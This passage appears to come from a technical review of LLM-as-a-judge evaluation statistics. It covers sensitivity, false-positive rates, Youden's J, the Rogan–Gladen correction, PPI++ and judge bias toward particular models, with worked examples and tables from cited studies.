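| Is it too lenient or too severe, and on which criteria? | Gold labels |
| Do its verdicts depend on how the prompt is worded? | Several wordings |
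| Would another judge give the same verdicts? | Several judges |
| Does it notice a particular kind of flaw? | Pairs of outputs with a known difference |
| Does it repeat its own verdicts? | Repeated runs of one prompt |
| Do the checklist points tend to go together? | One set of verdicts |
| Would an answer still pass with different checklist points? | One set of verdicts |

The last two questions are about the checklist and the answers, so statistics such as KR-20 can address them without gold labels or varied prompts.

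Asking a judge the same question in different words can show that it makes mistakes, even if nobody knows which verdicts are wrong. Suppose two wordings ask the same yes-or-no question and the judge's verdicts differ on 20% of outputs. One of the two verdicts must be wrong each time, so the error rates for the two wordings average at least 10%. A low rate of disagreement doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because both verdicts can be wrong when they agree.

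Two or three wordings are too few to measure this dependence precisely. Zhu simulated 200 studies, each with three wordings, of a judge whose scores depended only on the output and the wording. The reliability estimates mostly fell between 0.67 and 0.99, although the true variances were the same in every study. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings.

Edited pairs come closest to replacing gold labels, but people may still have to check them, as Chen and colleagues' discarded edits show. Edited pairs also can't measure leniency in scores. A judge that adds two points to every score will still lower its score by the right amount when an output gets worse, so it will pass every test of this kind. Estimating leniency requires gold scores, though not necessarily many. In Sunkavalli's essay study, correcting leniency with ten human-scored essays worked nearly as well as with 100.

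## When can a weak judge still compare models?

A judge that often mislabels individual outputs can still help measure how often a model misbehaves. To estimate that rate, researchers only need to know how many verdicts of each kind are wrong, not which ones.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Suppose that a share θ of a model's outputs is harmful. A judge flags a share s of the harmful outputs (its sensitivity) and a share f of the safe ones (its false-positive rate, or one minus its specificity). The share of all outputs that it flags is then

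p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + Jθ

because s − f is Youden's J.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 can still rank two models correctly. If 10% of the first model's outputs are harmful, the judge flags 8% of all outputs correctly and 9% by mistake, so the measured rate is 17%. If 20% of the second model's outputs are harmful, it flags 16% correctly and 8% by mistake, so the measured rate is 24%. Both rates are too high, but the order is right. Each measured rate equals the false-positive rate f plus J times the true rate, where J is sensitivity minus f. Subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels f and leaves J times the true difference. Here J is 0.70, so a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 7. Collot and colleagues derive the same result, which is their main reason for choosing judges by J.

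A small J makes differences harder to detect but doesn't reverse them. A judge with a J of 0.20 would shrink the same difference to 2 points and need roughly 12 times as many outputs to detect it as reliably.

This works only if s and f are the same for both models. Suppose the second model writes in a more polished style, so the judge flags only 60% of its harmful outputs and 2% of its safe ones. The measured rate is now 12% + 1.6%, or 13.6%, and the second model looks safer than the first even though it produces harmful outputs twice as often.

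With the first model's error rates, the judge would have flagged 24% of the second model's outputs. The change in style takes away 10.4 points, which is more than the 7 points that would have separated the models. In general, the order reverses when

θ₂(s₁ − s₂) + (1 − θ₂)(f₁ − f₂) > J₁(θ₂ − θ₁)

where the subscripts stand for the two models and the second has the higher true rate. In the example, missed harmful outputs account for 4.0 of the 10.4 points and avoided false alarms for 6.4, even though sensitivity changed more than the false-positive rate did. False alarms matter more because most outputs are safe.

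When a behavior is rare, a comparison between models depends almost entirely on the judge's false alarms. An increase of 0.02 points in the judge's false-positive rate would have been enough to produce the rise in disallowed sexual content that OpenAI's labels indicated for GPT-5.6, even if the model's behavior had not changed.

### Correcting the measured rate

If we know s and f, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

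θ = (p − f) / J

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It gives (0.17 − 0.10)/0.70, or 10%, for the first model. It gives (0.136 − 0.02)/0.58, or 20%, for the second, using the judge's error rates for that model's style.

In practice, researchers have to estimate s and f from a *calibration set* of outputs with gold labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out what this does to the uncertainty in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026. If the judge labels n outputs, and the calibration set has m₀ safe outputs and m₁ harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

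[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

The first term comes from the choice of outputs to judge, and the other two come from uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Because the terms are divided by J², halving J doubles the width of the interval, other things being equal.

With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 gold labels of each kind, the first model's corrected rate would be 10% plus or minus 8.3 points. Judging a million outputs would only reduce the margin to 7.6 points, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the judge's accuracy. With 1,000 judged outputs, a rule from Lee and colleagues would reduce the margin from 8.3 to 7.1 points by putting about 155 of the 200 labels on safe outputs.

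They tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and six models from 2023. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the votes for calibration and the rest for testing. The correction reduced the error in all six models' win rates, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

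The correction helps little when a judge misses most violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates a sensitivity of about 0.2 for a judge of AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge never raises false alarms and flags 10% of outputs, the true rate is about 50%. The paper offers this calculation only as an illustration, because the 0.2 is the share of defect types that the judge caught, not the share of defective outputs. A measured rate near zero is still informative when the sensitivity is known. For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.20 flags none of 1,000 outputs, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes, after a test in which the judge flagged nothing, that a measured rate near zero is uninformative.

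### Would the human labels do better alone?

Another option is to use the 200 gold labels on a random sample of the first model's outputs, without a judge. The margin would then be 4.2 points, about half the corrected judge's margin with 100 labels of each kind.

Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and it can label an unlimited number of outputs, the corrected estimate has the lower variance when

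q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² < θ(1 − θ)

The judge's accuracy, q, has to exceed about 0.85 for a behavior that occurs half the time and 0.99 for one that occurs 1% of the time. In the second case, the judge must be right more often than one that always answers "safe". None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

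*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a related limit, apparently from Dorner, Nastl and Hardt: if a judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, correcting its bias can reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most half. The limit matters most for the newest models, since a developer may have no judge more accurate than the model it is testing.

A better way to combine the two sources is to start from the gold labels and use the judge only for an adjustment. In a method called PPI++, the estimate is

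(gold rate in the labeled sample) + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the labeled sample)

The weight λ shrinks toward zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge leaves the human estimate unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that methods of this kind have lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, especially when J is small.

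PPI++ needs gold labels for outputs from every model, though, and the labeled sample has to be typical of the rest. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if violations are more common in the calibration set than in the evaluation set, as long as s and f stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan compared this correction with their own method, which converts a judge's scores into estimates of the gold scores. When the share of positive cases was lower or higher in the calibration set than in the evaluation set, their method was off by up to 14 points, and the Rogan–Gladen correction by less than one point on average. When the two sets matched, their method needed fewer labels.

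### Using one model's calibration for another

Applying the same Rogan–Gladen correction to every model can't change their order, because it subtracts the same f and divides by the same J each time. This limits the correction's main attraction, which is that developers could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. If the uncorrected rates put two models in the wrong order, the correction widens the false gap between them. In the polished-style example, using the judge's error rates on the first model would turn the second model's 13.6% into 5.1%, making the second model appear 4.9 points safer than the first instead of 3.4.

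Lee and colleagues report how often the correction recovered the true order of all six Chatbot Arena models. The correction changed the order, so they must have estimated separate error rates for each model.

| Judge | Votes used for calibration | Right order, uncorrected | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
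| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Gemini's uncorrected ranking put one of the 15 pairs of models in the wrong order every time, as we would expect from a judge whose error rates depend on the model it is judging. GPT-4.1's uncorrected ranking was already good, and correcting it with few labels added more error from noise than it removed from bias.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared calibration directly. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the gold labels, and a third of the questions served as the calibration set. Fiedler treated Qwen as an existing model with gold labels and Gemma as a newcomer without any. With Mistral Large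 as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen were as follows, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Method | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
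| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and the value for Gemma was too low to get a usable estimate from the judge's error rates on Gemma's answers. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal.

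PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. The error probably came from the labeled sample rather than the judge, since the published intervals imply that Gemma led by about 13 points on the calibration questions. With a weak judge, PPI++ mostly reproduces the result from the labeled sample, including its sampling error.

The size of the reversal follows from the bias in the newcomer's corrected rate. In the notation used here, Fiedler's formula for the bias is

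[θ(s_new − s_old) + (1 − θ)(f_new − f_old)] / J_old

where θ is the newcomer's true rate. The comparison has the wrong sign when this bias is opposite in direction to the true difference and larger than it. A near-tie is therefore easy to reverse. In math, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still reported a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically level.

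Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, along with sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity and specificity are essential because a judge can rank two models in the wrong order even when J is the same for both. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 on the first model, and a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0 on the second. J is 0.70 for both. If the true rates are 10% for the first model and 20% for the second, the judge would flag 17% of the first model's outputs and 14% of the second's. By this measure the judge discriminates equally well on both models, but it is more lenient toward the second.

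If researchers know why the error rates differ, they may be able to correct for the cause. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group and then averaging. This would fix a comparison in which one model's longer answers confuse the judge, but every extra group needs its own gold labels.

Grades with more than two levels cause another problem. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that constant judge behavior is enough to identify the ranking of models from two-level scores, but not from scores with three or more levels. For example, suppose a judge recognizes outputs that deserve a 3 but gives everything else a 1. A model whose outputs all deserve a 2 would average 1.0 instead of 2.0. A model with 60% of its outputs at 1 and 40% at 3 would average 1.8, which is correct, and would wrongly rank first. The ranking is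 wrong even though the judge treats both models the same way, because it can't tell a 2 from a 1.

### Why do model averages agree better?

People and LLM judges often agree more about models than about single outputs. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras had 151 people and three LLM judges rate outputs on five traits. Their ratings of single outputs correlated only 0.14 to 0.60, but averaging by model raised the correlations:

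| Trait | Model averages over the same 300 outputs | Human averages over 300 outputs, LLM averages over 2,500 | Reliability of the human averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Responsiveness | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Boldness | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Deference | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The second column of correlations better shows whether people and judges agree about the models' general behavior. In the first column, people and judges scored the same 12 or so outputs per model, so a model that happened to produce an unusually guarded reply would get higher guardedness scores from both. The deliberately wide range of scores among the 300 outputs also inflates the first column. But the human averages are noisy, so even a perfect judge would probably correlate with them at only about 0.79 on guardedness and 0.56 on verbosity.

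Averaging cancels disagreements that vary from output to output, but not a judge's fixed bias for or against a model, like the offsets in *CyclicJudge*. To illustrate both effects, suppose that models' true averages have a variance of 1 and that each single score, human or LLM, adds independent noise with a variance of 4. In the last column, the judge also has a fixed bias for or against each model, unrelated to the model's quality, with a variance of 1.

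| Outputs per model | Correlation of model averages, no fixed opinions | Correlation of model averages, with fixed opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The two judges are almost indistinguishable with one output per model. The difference between them shows up only in the averages, and it would remain however many outputs were used.

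Contreras's data contain a likely example. The LLM judges' average verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, while people's correlated 0.44. Noise in the human ratings explains part of that gap, but the LLM judges also seem to treat length as verbosity more than people do. Having them read more outputs would not change that.

Repeating the judgments doesn't help either, because it averages out only a judge's disagreement with itself, not its disagreement with other judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time and with other judges' verdicts 76% of the time.

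A judge's fixed opinion of a model can be accurate and still mislead. If the judge recognizes a model's style and scores it by reputation, its average score for each model may look very accurate. Similarly, a baseline given only the writers' names could predict which video descriptions people preferred. But the judge would miss a change in the model's behavior that left its style intact.

Changing the judge reorders the models in some benchmarks but not in others. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, three LLM judges differed mainly in strictness and ranked the models in the same order. A security expert graded a sample with the same rubric, and the expert's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the LLM judges' scores. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which had judges assess marketing ideas, the ranking often changed with the judge. The judges'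 rank correlations with human panels were typically 0.35 or lower, and some judges favored particular models. Such preferences probably have less influence when judges apply a detailed rubric than when they answer a question of taste.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* found intermediate results when five judges compared nine AI systems. The median kappa for single verdicts was 0.217, but the median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) for the systems was 0.667, which corresponds to agreement on the order of 30 of the 36 pairs. One judge's tau was only 0.167, or 21 of the 36 pairs, little better than chance. The judges tended to disagree with people about the same cases, so a majority vote of all five did no better than the best single judge.

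### Which component does each use need?

| Use | What the judge needs | Errors that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how often one model misbehaves | Elevation that is small or known well enough to correct, and a J clearly above zero | Mistakes on single outputs that cancel in the total |
| Ranking models | Differential elevation, with models as the cases | Equal leniency toward every model |
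| Selecting the best answer to a prompt | Discrimination among answers to that prompt | Equal leniency toward all the answers |
| Flagging single outputs | Discrimination between outputs, and a threshold that suits the base rate and the cost of each mistake | None, since every wrong verdict affects an output |

Developers who compare the rates of several behaviors to decide which to work on first also need stereotype accuracy. To learn which model is unusually prone to which behavior, they need differential accuracy.

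A judge that ranks models correctly may still be unable to choose between two answers from the same model, so success at one use is weak evidence of success at another.

Correcting a rate also doesn't correct the individual verdicts. For the first model in the example, the judge flags 17 of every 100 outputs, and 8 of those are harmful. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true rate of 10%, but it doesn't identify which 8 flagged outputs are harmful or which 2 harmful outputs the judge missed. If only 1% of outputs were harmful, about 7% of the flagged outputs would be harmful. People could review the flagged outputs to remove false alarms, but they would still miss a fifth of the harmful outputs unless they also checked some that the judge had passed.
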